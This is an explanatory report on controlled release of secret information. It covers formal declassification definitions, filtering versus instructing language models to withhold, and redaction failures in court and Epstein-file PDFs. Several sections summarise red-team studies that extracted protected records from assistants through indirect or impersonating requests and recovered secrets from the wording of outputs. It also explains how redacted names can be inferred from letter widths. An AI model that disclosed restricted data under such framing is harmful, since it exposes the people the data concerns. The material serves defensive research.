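Goguen and Meseguer's original test deletes ("purges") every action by anyone who may not influence the reader, and requires the reader to see the same thing as before. That would delete both reports, so the downgrader could never pass on anything from either. Rushby, following work by Thomas Haigh and William Young, deletes an action only if no permitted chain of later actions connects it to the reader. The first report stays, because the downgrader ran after it. The second goes, because nothing could have carried it to the reader. If α is the sequence of actions before the reader looks, a is the act of looking, and "test" gives what the reader sees, the condition is:

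> test(α, a) = test(ipurge(α, reader), a)

Here "ipurge" is the more selective deletion. Researchers needed several attempts to reach this formula. Goguen and Meseguer's first method for such policies was wrong, and Rushby argued that a central theorem in Haigh and Young's treatment was probably wrong too. He used a computer to check the proof of his own version.

Intransitive noninterference guarantees that no information gets around the downgrader, but leaves open what the downgrader does with it. Rushby gives the example of a device that encrypts the body of each message but lets the address bypass the encryption so that the network can deliver the message. The policy can require everything to go through either the encryption unit or the bypass, but Rushby treats what those components must do as a separate problem in a footnote. A faulty bypass could therefore send out whole messages in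 plain text without breaking the policy. Similarly, the overwritten salary average satisfies intransitive noninterference as long as the downgrader publishes it.

Aslan Askarov and Andrei Sabelfeld's gradual release, from 2007, applies a similar idea to the lines of a program. It follows what an attacker who knows the program could work out after each public output. Let k(o₁, …, oᵢ) be the set of initial secrets that are consistent with the outputs so far. The set gets smaller as the attacker learns more. A program satisfies gradual release if

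> k(o₁, …, oᵢ) = k(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

for every output oᵢ that does not come from a marked release.

Before the salary program runs, an outsider must consider every possible list of salaries. Publishing the average leaves only lists that average 40, which gradual release allows because the programmer marked that output. If the program then prints "finished", the set of possible lists stays the same. If it instead prints "Ana earns less than Ben" without a mark, the set shrinks and the program fails the definition. But gradual release doesn't limit how far the set may shrink at a marked release. The version with the overwritten average leaves only lists in which Ana earns 30, and it passes because the set shrinks only at the marked line.

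### When information may leave

Some policies make a release wait for an event. A shop, for example, might send a software key only after confirming payment. Such a policy can also make one release depend on another. Suppose A is a one-time pad, a random key for a single message, and B is the message encrypted with it. Either is harmless alone, but anyone who has both can read the message. A policy can allow the release of each only if the other has not been released. Delimited release cannot express this, because it treats every escape hatch in the program as released.

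Other policies limit how fast a secret can leak. Dennis Volpano and Geoffrey Smith designed a type system for password checking that prevents a program from leaking the whole secret in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the secret's length. Related policies accept a small probability of a leak. Sabelfeld and Sands hesitantly class these under "when", reasoning that a small probability means leaks are infrequent.

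### Checks on the definitions themselves

A definition can look sensible and still accept an obviously insecure program. Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for testing definitions.

Semantic consistency is the principle that whether a definition accepts a program should not change when a part containing no declassification is replaced with an equivalent part. The line `if ana > ana then avg := 0` does nothing, because no number is greater than itself. A definition that accepts a program without this line but rejects the same program with it violates the principle.

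Conservativity means that a program with no declassification is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference.

Monotonicity of release requires that marking more declassifications in a secure program never makes it insecure. A version of intransitive noninterference by Heiko Mantel and David Sands violates this principle. For example, a program might leave `avg` unchanged whether or not Ana earns 42, but mark the step as a declassification only if she does. Mantel and Sands's definition assumes that an attacker can see a declassification happen, so the mark reveals whether Ana earns 42 and makes an otherwise secure program insecure.

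Non-occlusion means that a permitted release cannot hide another leak. Delimited release violates this principle because it collects escape hatches from the whole program text, including parts that never run. A programmer can put `declassify(ana)` in a branch that the program never reaches and then publish Ana's salary elsewhere without marking that release as a declassification.

Sabelfeld and Sands also test a deliberately poor definition, "naive release". It accepts a program if any two runs with the same public inputs either look the same to the public or include a declassification in at least one of them. A program could declassify the average, print all three salaries and still pass. Their results include:

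| Definition | Semantic consistency | Conservativity | Monotonicity | Non-occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimited release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relaxed noninterference | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robust declassification | Yes, with a stronger attacker than usual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intransitive noninterference (Mantel and Sands) | Yes, with a stronger attacker than usual | Yes | No | Yes |
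| Naive release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Naive release does as well on the principles as delimited release, although only delimited release rejects the overwritten average. Robust declassification meets all four principles and still accepts the overwritten average when the insider acts alone. An organisation can therefore use the principles to find a faulty definition, but not to decide which of the four questions its rule needs to answer. Sabelfeld and Sands do not require every policy to meet every principle, but they treat a failure as a sign of possible weakness that needs a justification. Mantel and Reinhard (2007) used the four questions and the principles when they proposed three new conditions in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*.

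### A function that somebody can write down

The salary example suits these methods well. Each secret has its own variable, the permitted release is a one-line formula, and the program is short enough to analyse step by step. But Li and Zdancewic's type system cannot enforce some policies that use only simple arithmetic, such as one that allows the release of (x + p) × p, where x is secret and p is public. The system checks one operation at a time, and the policy does not permit the release of x + p.

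The Ardell report has no variable called SOURCE, and the clues to the port official's identity are spread through the text. The release rule allows "the likely disruption and its timing", and a person can apply that rule to one report. To use the rule as an escape hatch, somebody would have to write a function that extracts exactly that information from any report, so that a checker could tell whether two reports agree on it.

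Work on language models has so far kept this requirement. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a probabilistic form of noninterference for programs that call a language model, with computer-checked proofs. Their system labels a conversation according to everything the program has sent to the model. A summary of a Secret report therefore stays Secret until an explicit step changes its label. Whether a model's rewriting could justify that step is a separate question. The definitions above apply to the step only if someone can write down and analyse what it releases.

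## Deciding whether the model should see the restricted text

An organisation that cannot write its release rule as a function can still control what a language model reads. It can remove every document the reader is not allowed to see before running the model, so that the model has no restricted text to reveal. Or it can let the model read everything and tell it what to withhold. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, a model given only the permitted documents is an ordinary program running at the reader's level, while a model told to withhold text is a trusted subject.

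### Two paths for one question

Suppose an official in a partner government asks the Corvanian service's assistant whether the Ardell container terminal will be open on 11 June. The service's files hold the Secret report and an unclassified notice of the terminal's opening hours. A system that filters would handle the question like this:

1. A search program lists the documents that may be relevant, here the report and the notice.
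2. A gate, which is a short conventional program, compares the official's permissions with each label. It rejects the report and accepts the notice.
3. The system fetches the notice and gives it to the model with the question.
4. The model answers that the terminal opens at six in the morning.

A system that relies on instructed withholding would take a different path:

1. The search program fetches both documents.
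2. Software gives the model both texts, the question, the official's role and the release rule.
3. The model writes an answer and the system sends it.

That answer could give the partners the warning they need, or it could reveal the source. The filtered answer cannot reveal the source, but it omits the closure. The partners can get the warning from a filtered answer only if somebody has already written a tearline and filed it under its own label.

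### What filtering leaves to trust

The filtered path follows the design in *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026). The gate reads labels and the requester's permissions, but not the request or the documents, so no wording of a question can widen access. It must run before the system ranks the search results, because a ranking based on secret contents can reveal something about them. In a test with 24 invented users and 105 clinical documents, the gate made the decision the policy required for all 2,520 user-document pairs. This shows that the gate follows its labels, but the labels may still be wrong.

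Thornton and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the labels once, in advance, using six models in seven configurations. The models put 78 to 86 per cent of documents in the right sensitivity tier, but in the worst case they reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23 per cent. Labelling the same documents five times with an identical request changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the configuration. On 214 cases drawn from court rulings about American health privacy law, the most accurate configuration was right 87.8 per cent of the time, yet it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. The researchers want accountable people to write the policy, because who may read a document depends on rules made outside it.

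A filter can also have an ordinary programming fault. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions from an organisation's emails and files, and administrators can set a rule that excludes anything labelled Confidential. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was summarising Confidential emails despite such a rule. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let through items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and it was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The filter in front of the model failed, so the model received the emails and summarised them.

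TahawulTech reported that Microsoft told BBC News the user had written the emails, and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. If so, the failure exposed labelled emails to the model but not to any unauthorised reader. Office365ITPros points out that checking the Sent Items folder looks like an easy test. Filters have the advantage that a tester can try every folder, and a repaired filter does not let a labelled email through even once in a thousand runs.

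The same article reports that, once the filter worked, Copilot told the tester it had found an internal reference to an invented project but could not disclose the contents. At Ardell, the official would learn from such a reply that the service holds a restricted report about the terminal. Thornton and colleagues instead allow their system to withhold a document silently.

### A separate model for each level

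Filtering can also happen during training. An organisation can train a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a shared model) on each level's or department's documents, and load only the adapters that a reader's clearance allows. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) describes two such systems, PermLLM and AdapterSwap. An adapter trained only on Confidential documents has learned nothing from Secret ones that it could reveal.

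The main drawback is upkeep, which grows with the number of roles, levels and domains, as *Permit* (2026) notes. Four levels and ten compartments give 4 × 2¹⁰, or 4,096, possible labels, far too many to train a separate model for each. AdapterSwap reduces the number by combining adapters when a request arrives. But when a document's label changes, somebody still has to retrain an adapter, whereas a gate needs only the new label. The method also assumes clear boundaries between domains, but the Ardell report has a Secret source and a releasable warning in adjoining sentences, so a Confidential adapter would have no information about the strike.

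### Telling the model what to withhold

The main argument for letting the model see everything is that real documents mix restricted and unrestricted information. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and adds that an organisation with millions of documents cannot split and label every passage. An organisation's rules usually cover types of information, such as salaries or diagnoses, wherever they appear. A model that reads the whole file can apply such a rule to a question nobody foresaw, if it follows the rule.

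Databases allow a clear test because software can determine exactly which tables and columns a question needs. Klisura and colleagues gave models a question, a user's role and that role's permissions, and asked them to write a database query or refuse. On the harder of two collections, GPT-4o-mini refused 76 per cent of the forbidden requests. The figure rose to 95 per cent when one model wrote the query and a second call checked it against the permissions. Longer and more complex policies made every setup less reliable. These models are now old and small, but separating the writing from the checking has also helped in later work.

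A model's refusal of direct requests for confidential data is a poor guide to whether it will disclose the data when asked indirectly. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models the records of three invented people and a rule that each person could receive only their own. A logged-in user then asked for someone else's data, either directly or in a request framed as checking an entry. A stricter version of the rule explicitly forbade confirming or correcting other people's details. The table shows the percentage of requests that led the larger model in each family to expose the record.

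| Model | Direct request | Indirect request | Indirect request, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 4 | 95 | 88 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 66 | 21 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8 | 62 | 50 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemma's row shows that some models can resist this framing completely. Yet when asked yes-or-no questions about whether another person was older than the user, Gemma was right 96 per cent of the time. A filter that searches the output for names and numbers would miss such an answer. A refusal can also reveal information. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with step-by-step reasoning switched on refused to say in 75 per cent of cases where the person had a psychiatric diagnosis and in 25 per cent where they did not.

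The models also differed in how reliably they checked exceptions to a release rule. Otroshi Shahreza added an exception for registered representatives, who could receive the data of the person they represented. Qwen3 8B gave the record to 96 per cent of genuine representatives, but also to 91 per cent of users who claimed to be a representative while logged in as somebody else. Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 32B compared the claimed identity with the logged-in one and gave the record to at most 6 per cent of these users. Conventional software could make that comparison without error.

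Assistants also overshare when nobody is trying to trick them. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks, usually with four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get. DeepSeek-R1 leaked at least one sensitive fact in 15.8 per cent of tasks, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Grok-3 did so in 50.9 per cent. But DeepSeek-R1 passed on only 53 per cent of the facts that the recipient needed. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut its leak rate from 27.8 to 21.3 per cent, but also cut the share of needed facts it conveyed from 93 to 81 per cent. When told to consider the sender's and recipient's roles instead, GPT-5 leaked at almost the same reduced rate and conveyed 85 per cent of the needed facts. The leak rate nearly doubled when users pressed for a thorough answer and listed the relevant sources.

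These figures do not predict how often a deployed assistant would leak. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark for computer-use agents, warns against reading its leakage rates as estimates of real harm, because its designers chose difficult scenarios. Most of the models in *CI-Work* date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to infer from the situation what was sensitive, whereas an assistant at Ardell would have a written release rule. The trade-off is harder to dismiss, since the instructions that reduced leaks also led models to leave out facts the recipient needed.

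### Secrets that shape the wording

All these tests look for a restricted fact in the answer, but a secret can also influence a text that never states it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared. A second model was then shown two stories and asked which was written with a given secret. For the model that leaked most, it chose correctly 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. When told to avoid every association with the word, most models strayed so far from the subject that the second model did worse than chance, so reversing its answers recovered much of the signal. Short jokes leaked nothing, largely because the models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret. A tearline, with its few sentences and fixed form, should therefore leave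 less room for such traces than a long briefing.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with numbers. Eight commercial models refused every direct request for a protected number. But small decoding models trained on each model's ordinary answers recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also recovered 82 per cent of four-digit secrets from Opus, though two of the eight models leaked nothing at that length. The leaks probably occur because a model told to protect a number also avoids it in its ordinary answers. With Opus, a long, emphatic confidentiality policy made the digits much easier to recover than a single terse line did.

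This attack needs access to the same model, knowledge of the secret's length and usually a suitable task, since open-ended writing revealed almost nothing. One warning about a port would give an attacker little evidence, but a year of answers to a partner's questions would give much more. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence would have to make the model's outputs almost equally likely whatever the protected value is, which amounts to a probabilistic form of noninterference. A filtered model automatically meets that condition for any document it never receives.

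### Training a model to grade its answers

Training a model to withhold information can be more reliable than prompting it to. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes a single model trained to answer or refuse according to the user's role. Srivastav and colleagues wanted something closer to a tearline, where an intern and an executive who ask the same question get different amounts of detail. Their model sees the complete record and the user's role. During training, one judging model estimates how much of each answer comes from each band of sensitivity, and the answer scores higher when the mixture suits the role. Another judging model checks the answer against a list of forbidden facts and lowers the score for any it finds, including paraphrased or rounded versions.

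On business and clinical records, this method produced appropriate disclosure in 53 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 7 to 51 per cent for the alternatives, which included prompting. It needs training records with their layers of sensitivity already marked, but doesn't need those marks after training. It also relies on other defences against prompt injection. Because the trained model failed in at least one in ten cases, its answers would still need to be checked before they reached a reader with lower clearance.

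### A check outside the conversation

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FLOWSEAL, a system that adds such a check to an assistant that can read its user's private records and also deals with outsiders. The researchers first tested a defence written entirely as instructions, which told the assistant to verify identities and obtain the owner's consent before sharing anything. With this defence, the assistant leaked 3 per cent or less of the sensitive items under earlier attacks, but 44 to 76 per cent under three new attacks that disguised disclosure as routine office work. The instructions applied only when the assistant recognised a request for information, and the attacker controlled how the request looked.

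FLOWSEAL moves that decision into ordinary code:

1. **Provenance labels.** Each protected record carries its owner and the people who may receive it. The labels can come from the email system or a file's existing permissions, so the assistant does not have to infer what is sensitive.
2. **Tracking.** The system notes which records the assistant has read. A summary of two records needs permission for both.
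3. **Interception.** Code stops every outgoing message, edit or share before it happens. It allows those addressed to trusted recipients and blocks those addressed to blacklisted ones. For anyone else, it looks for protected records that the recipient may not receive.
4. **An isolated check.** If there are any, a separate model call receives only those records and the proposed output. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED, with no explanation that could leak something.

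The assistant can also ask the owner for consent, but the interception works even if it never does.

Let ℓ(c) be the label of the content and ℓ(d) that of the destination. Outside destinations have the lowest label, the assistant's working memory a higher one and protected records the highest. With ⊑ meaning "is no higher than", FLOWSEAL permits a write only if:

> ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d), or check(c, d) = SAFE

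FLOWSEAL's theorem is that no sequence of actions can send an outsider anything derived from a protected record unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. A write is allowed only if its label is not above the reader's or the checking model answers SAFE. Once the assistant has read a protected record, everything it writes carries a label above the outsider's, so only a SAFE answer can let the write through. The assistant therefore no longer belongs to the trusted computing base, which is also the aim of *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), where labels are tracked inside agents. FLOWSEAL's trusted computing base does include the checking model, the interception code and the labels.

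FLOWSEAL leaked 0.5 per cent of items in the test where the written instructions had leaked 52.2 per cent. Its leakage ranged from 0 to 3.3 per cent across all eight attacks. With FLOWSEAL, the assistant completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks. With the best of the other defences it completed 75.9 per cent, but that defence leaked 31.8 per cent of items in the same test. Removing the interception raised FLOWSEAL's leakage to 28.4 per cent. Replacing the checker with a fixed answer of BLOCKED kept leakage low, but the assistant then completed no harmless tasks. FLOWSEAL added about 37 per cent to the running time and less than two cents to the cost of each run.

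An attacker can try more than once, though, and in the 0.5 per cent test at least one item leaked in 1 per cent of runs. The guarantee also covers only registered records, and in one failure the assistant released a health detail that nobody had registered. The threat model excludes prompt injection, but at Ardell the checker would read the full report, including the union leaflet with its hidden instruction.

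FLOWSEAL also withholds a lot of information that it should share. The harmless tasks needed no protected information, so they did not test for this. In tests where disclosure was the right outcome and owners would consent if asked, FLOWSEAL shared only 32.7 per cent of the permitted items, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 per cent for the other defences, partly because its assistant asked for consent less often.

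The checker would block the Ardell warning, because it must block anything derivable from a protected record and the date of the disruption comes from the Secret report. It would block even a perfect tearline, just as it would block the source's name. The service could ask the report's owner to approve each warning. Alternatively, it could register only the source and the meeting as protected, so that the disruption could be released, but someone would first have to separate those details from the disruption in the text.

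## Removing marked passages, and how redaction fails

Suppose a reviewer has marked every word that must be removed from the Ardell report. The removal can still fail. Courts and agencies keep publishing documents from which readers can recover the redacted words, either because the words are still in the file or because readers can infer them from the rest of the document.

### What a PDF contains

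Redacted documents usually reach the public as PDFs. Freedom to Tinker's *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (2011), a post by the researcher Timothy Lee, explains that a PDF describes a page as a series of drawing commands. A simplified page from the Ardell report might contain these two lines:

```
BT  /F1 12 Tf  72 700 Td  (An officer of the Corvanian service) Tj  ET
0 g  70 696 175 15 re  f
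```

The first line selects a 12-point font, moves to a position on the page and draws the words. The second chooses black and fills a rectangle over them. A PDF viewer carries out the commands in order, so the reader sees a black box, but the words are still in the first line and anyone can copy them. In a raster image, which is a grid of coloured pixels, turning pixels black destroys whatever they showed before.

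A PDF can also hold text that never appears on the page. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, describes several places to look:

- **Metadata** records such things as the title, the author, the creation date and the software.
- **Earlier versions** can survive an edit, because a program may add its changes to the end of the file and leave the original in place. A viewer shows only the latest version.
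- **A hidden text layer** often accompanies a scanned page. Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the letters in an image, adds invisible text so that people can search the page. A box drawn on the image does not remove that text.

### Text left under the box

In February 2021, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands filed an amended lawsuit against the estate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, with black boxes over some paragraphs. The filing became an exhibit in another case in 2022, and the US Justice Department posted it online in December 2025. Within days, readers found that they could copy the text under the boxes. In *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*, Cohen traced the faulty redaction to the original filing.

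Lee measured how common this failure was in PACER, the online records system of the US federal courts. He wrote software to search a collection of 1.8 million PACER documents for black rectangles, and it found them in about 2,000. The software then looked for text under the rectangles and flagged a few hundred documents, which Lee examined by hand. The redaction had failed in 194 of them. About 130 of these came from commercial lawsuits and exposed trade secrets such as sales figures, while others revealed medical details or the names of witnesses and jurors.

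The failures amount to 1 in 9,300 of all the documents, but nearly 1 in 10 of those with black rectangles. The true number may be higher, because the software could not detect failures in scanned pages without a text layer. The collection was not a random sample, but Lee thought that PACER as a whole, with about 500 million documents, probably contained tens of thousands of failures.

His follow-up, Princeton CITP's *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?* (2011), looked at what people were trying to hide. Of 6,208 redacted documents, 4,315 concealed Social Security numbers, which software could have removed automatically. About 1,000 contained other confidential information that would be risky to expose.

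### Data the page does not show

Wyatt examined a small random sample of the 4,085 PDFs that the Justice Department published on 19 December 2025 from its files on Epstein. The department had removed most of the metadata. It had also converted photographs to plain bitmaps, probably because JPEG files can contain a camera's serial number and location. But Wyatt found a leftover metadata record with a file's creation time and the name of the department's OCR software. Ordinary PDF software did not display the record because the latest version of the file no longer pointed to it.

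This record was harmless, but an author's name could survive the same way. Wyatt also warns against relying on a single inspection tool. One common program classified 209 of the files as PDF version 1.3, while another classified 3,817 that way because it missed changes added at the end of the files.

### Letter widths that identify a name

Even after the words have gone, the size of the gap is a clue. In Times New Roman, an "m" is nearly three times as wide as an "i". Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, list the exact widths, and these are enough to show the danger at Ardell. Suppose a fuller version of the report named the source, and that the six people who knew the strike date had these invented surnames, each with six letters:

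| Surname | Width in 12-point Times New Roman |
|---|---|
| Bellis | 9.9 mm |
| Tarrin | 10.6 mm |
| Lindal | 11.1 mm |
| Kessel | 11.3 mm |
| Harrow | 12.9 mm |
| Moreno | 13.4 mm |

A gap of 11.3 mm identifies Kessel. In Courier, where every letter has the same width, the six names would leave identical gaps.

PDFs made with Microsoft Word reveal more about a redacted name than its width. Word's internal letter widths differ slightly from those of the font in the PDF, and the differences add up from left to right along a line. When the total gets large enough, Word corrects it by moving a letter, often by too little to see. The corrections after a name therefore depend partly on the letters in the name. If someone redacts the finished PDF, many tools delete the name but leave the corrections in place.

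Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools. Two left all the text under the redaction box, and the others preserved at least the approximate width of the missing words. To measure how much information leaked, the researchers laid out passages from *New York Times* articles as PDFs. They put each name from a long list in the same place, deleted it and recorded the positions of the remaining letters. An attacker cannot distinguish two names that leave those letters in identical positions.

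They measured the leak in bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. American surnames carry about 13.1 bits of uncertainty when common names count for more than rare ones. In 10-point type, a deleted surname leaked the following:

| Font and software | Bits leaked | Chance of guessing the surname |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no corrections | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
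| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

Courier leaked 2.7 bits.

Real documents were harder to attack. The researchers searched three collections of US government records and found 778 redactions that matched Word's pattern closely enough to test, 711 of them in records released under the Freedom of Information Act. Using a list of about seven million names and name combinations, they narrowed only three of the 711 to a single name, and for 382 they found no match on the list. They therefore describe the method as a way to rule names out rather than discover them. It does the most harm when the attacker already has a short list of names, as at Ardell.

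They checked the method on court documents that still had the name under the redaction box, so they knew the correct answer. In one document, they deleted the name of a man they call "Mr. Hamilton" and tried to recover it. Their software returned 24 candidates, including the correct name.

Converting the page to an image reduces the leak but does not stop it. In a small test at 300 dots per inch, the width of a gap still leaked about 8 bits, down from 11. The safest method, which the National Security Agency recommends, is to replace the sensitive words in the original word-processing file with meaningless letters before making the PDF. Where the rules forbid changing the text, Bland and colleagues suggest redacting the whole line, or giving boxes a standard width and removing the corrections. Some courts and agencies may not accept these changes, because they make the release a less exact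 copy of the original.

### Mismatched copies and revealing context

Redaction can fail when one copy of a document reveals what another hides. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) reports that a set of files published by the Justice Department contained two versions of the same call to an official tip line. A bleep covers the caller's phone number in one version, but the caller's full name and contact details are audible in the other.

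Correcting a release can cause the same problem. If an agency replaces a file with a more heavily redacted one, anyone who saved the first copy can compare the two and see which words the agency considers sensitive. DW's reporters used saved copies to find files that had changed after publication.

The words around a gap can also limit what fits inside it. In a scholarly archive of national security records, Bland and colleagues found nine vulnerable redactions that each hid a country, a nationality or an acronym. By testing only words of the right kind, they reduced five of the nine to a single candidate. In a sample of 100 redactions from all their collections, three hid only pronouns, which they considered trivial to guess.

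### The Epstein files

The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which became law on 19 November 2025, gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its unclassified records on Epstein and his associates. The department could withhold information for five reasons, including to protect victims' identities, but not to spare anyone embarrassment. Blanche (2025), then the deputy attorney general, told Congress that staff had to review every page for possible redactions. By 30 January 2026 the department had published about 3.5 million pages, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) in a lawsuit by the journalist Katie Phang.

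Technical failures seem to have caused little of the harm. In the files Wyatt sampled, the department had correctly burned the black boxes into the page images. The recoverable text he traced came from older court documents, such as the Virgin Islands filing. Some pages did use Courier, a fixed-width font, so readers could count the missing characters.

Missed names did far more damage. On 2 February the department took down several thousand documents and media files that it acknowledged might have included details identifying victims, and blamed "human or technical error". Six months later, DW found dozens of files that could still identify survivors, witnesses or informants. In one transcript, the department had redacted a survivor's name on every page but the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. In a California case about the exposure of more than 100 survivors, the department argues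 that the disclosure was not wilful, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*.

The department is also accused of withholding too much. Phang objected to its redaction of names in at least eight email exchanges with Epstein and in documents about possible co-conspirators. In June 2026 Judge Emmet Sullivan granted her a preliminary injunction. The department had disputed the court's jurisdiction but had not answered her objections, so he treated them as conceded and did not rule on each redaction. He also noted that the department had redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages for legal privilege, which is not one of the Act's five reasons for withholding material.

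The department then defended its redactions as appropriate, according to ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026). In a filing later in July, it admitted one mistake, redacting one of Epstein's own email addresses (Ms. Magazine's *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General*, 2026).

The department has disclosed little about its use of AI. In November 2026 it filed a declaration naming Everlaw, a document review platform, as the software its reviewers used. Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) notes that Everlaw offers generative AI tools but that it was unclear whether the reviewers had used them for the redactions in dispute. The declaration is therefore not evidence that a language model missed the names or made the correct redactions.

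### Guessing with a language model

Klein accepts that black boxes over redacted text make a release more credible, but argues that language models could help hostile governments work out what the boxes hide. A model learns to predict missing text from its surroundings, which is close to the task of filling in a redaction. It might detect patterns of wording that a person would miss, such as an adjective that officials tend to use only about one kind of technology, and it could process far more documents than a small team of analysts. The model could be useful even if many of its predictions were wrong, because the analysts could discard those and investigate the rest.

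An adversary could train such a model on leaked or stolen American documents. Klein thinks the best material would be pairs of redacted and complete versions of the same document, since these show what officials tend to hide. He points out that a release has to withstand future models as well as today's. He wants agencies to attack their own documents with language models before publishing them. He opposes drastically cutting what they release because he thinks that would damage public trust.

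Klein reasons from how models work and does not report an experiment. In 2022, Bland and colleagues found language processing too imprecise for predicting redacted words, but models have improved a great deal since. Their own method required a person to read the surrounding text and choose which list of names or words to test, a step they noted machine learning could automate. A current model might propose likely candidates from the context, and the letter positions could then eliminate most of them.

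Researchers could test fairly directly whether a model can recover redacted text by using documents that an agency first published with redactions and later released in full. They would ask the model to fill the gaps and compare its guesses with the original text. The full versions would have to be absent from the model's training data, since otherwise it might reproduce text it was trained on.

### A removal check list

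These checks apply to the exact file that will go out, including any attachment that another office has already redacted.

| Check | Failure it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Copy all the text out of the file and search it for the removed words. Then delete every drawn rectangle and look underneath. | The Virgin Islands filing and the 194 PACER documents |
| Inspect metadata, comments, hidden text and earlier versions with at least two tools. | The leftover metadata record in the Epstein PDFs |
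| Replace sensitive words before making the PDF, or standardise the width of the boxes and remove Word's corrections. | The recovery of "Mr. Hamilton" from letter positions |
| Search every page and recording for each protected name, including its variants. | The survivor's name on the last page of the transcript |
| Find all copies of each item, including partial and altered ones, and compare their redactions. | The unredacted copy of the tip-line call |
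| Ask someone who has not seen the source text, with a language model to help, to fill in the gaps. | The countries and acronyms in the national security archive |
| Match every redaction to a reason that the release rule allows. | The black box over Epstein's own email address |

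## Finding sensitive passages by machine

Every method of removal assumes that somebody has already found the words to remove. The best-measured attempts to automate that search come from hospitals, whose notes are valuable to medical researchers but full of patients' names. Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, put a clinician's speed when searching by hand at about 18,000 words an hour. At that rate, one clinician would have needed more than 12,000 hours to search their roughly 220 million words.

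The American health privacy law HIPAA offers two ways to make a note releasable, a process usually called de-identification. An expert can determine that the risk of anyone identifying the patient is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, addresses, telephone numbers and most dates. Researchers have mostly tested programs against the list, because people generally agree on whether a word is a surname.

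### What counts as a miss

Take an invented note: "Jan de Vries, who has Parkinson's disease, came from Newton on 4 May." It has three identifiers, made up of six words: the patient's name, the town and the date. Suppose a detector marks "Jan", "Vries", "Newton", "4" and "May", but also marks "Parkinson's disease" because Parkinson can be a surname. Two measures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of marked items that really are sensitive. Here it is 5 words out of 7, or 71 per cent.
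- Recall, the share of truly sensitive items found, is 5 words out of 6, or 83 per cent.

Low precision leads to over-withholding, and low recall leads to release errors. Recall also depends on the unit counted. The detector found only two of the three identifiers completely, so its recall per identifier is 67 per cent. Its recall per document is zero, because the note still contains part of a name. Recall per word gives the missed "de" the same weight as a missed "Vries", although only the surname would help anyone find the patient.

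Scoring rules also differ. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits, 2007) describes a 2006 contest in which one scoring method counted an identifier as correct only if the program chose the right category and the exact boundaries. A program that marked a date as a patient number lost credit, even though either label would have led to the date's removal.

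Many studies combine precision P and recall R in an F-measure, 2PR / (P + R), which gives them equal weight. Equal weighting suits a contest better than a release decision, because wrongly deleting a word and publishing a sensitive name rarely do equal harm.

### The record before language models

Neamatullah and colleagues' program used lists and handwritten rules. It compared each word with the names of the hospital's patients and staff, and with general lists of names and places. If a name was also an ordinary word, such as "Will", the program removed it only when the context suggested a person, for example after "Mr." or "daughter". It used number patterns to identify dates and telephone numbers. The program then searched the note again for any name it had already found.

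The program had 97 per cent recall on the nursing notes that the researchers used to develop it, and they estimated 94 per cent on new notes. Single clinicians had ranged from 63 to 94 per cent, averaging 81. Combining the marks of two clinicians raised the average to 94 per cent, and combining three raised it to 98. The program's recall was therefore about as good as that of two clinicians, but it deleted far more harmless text. For example, it deleted the abbreviation "PERL, MAE", which describes the patient's pupils and limbs but looks like a person's name.

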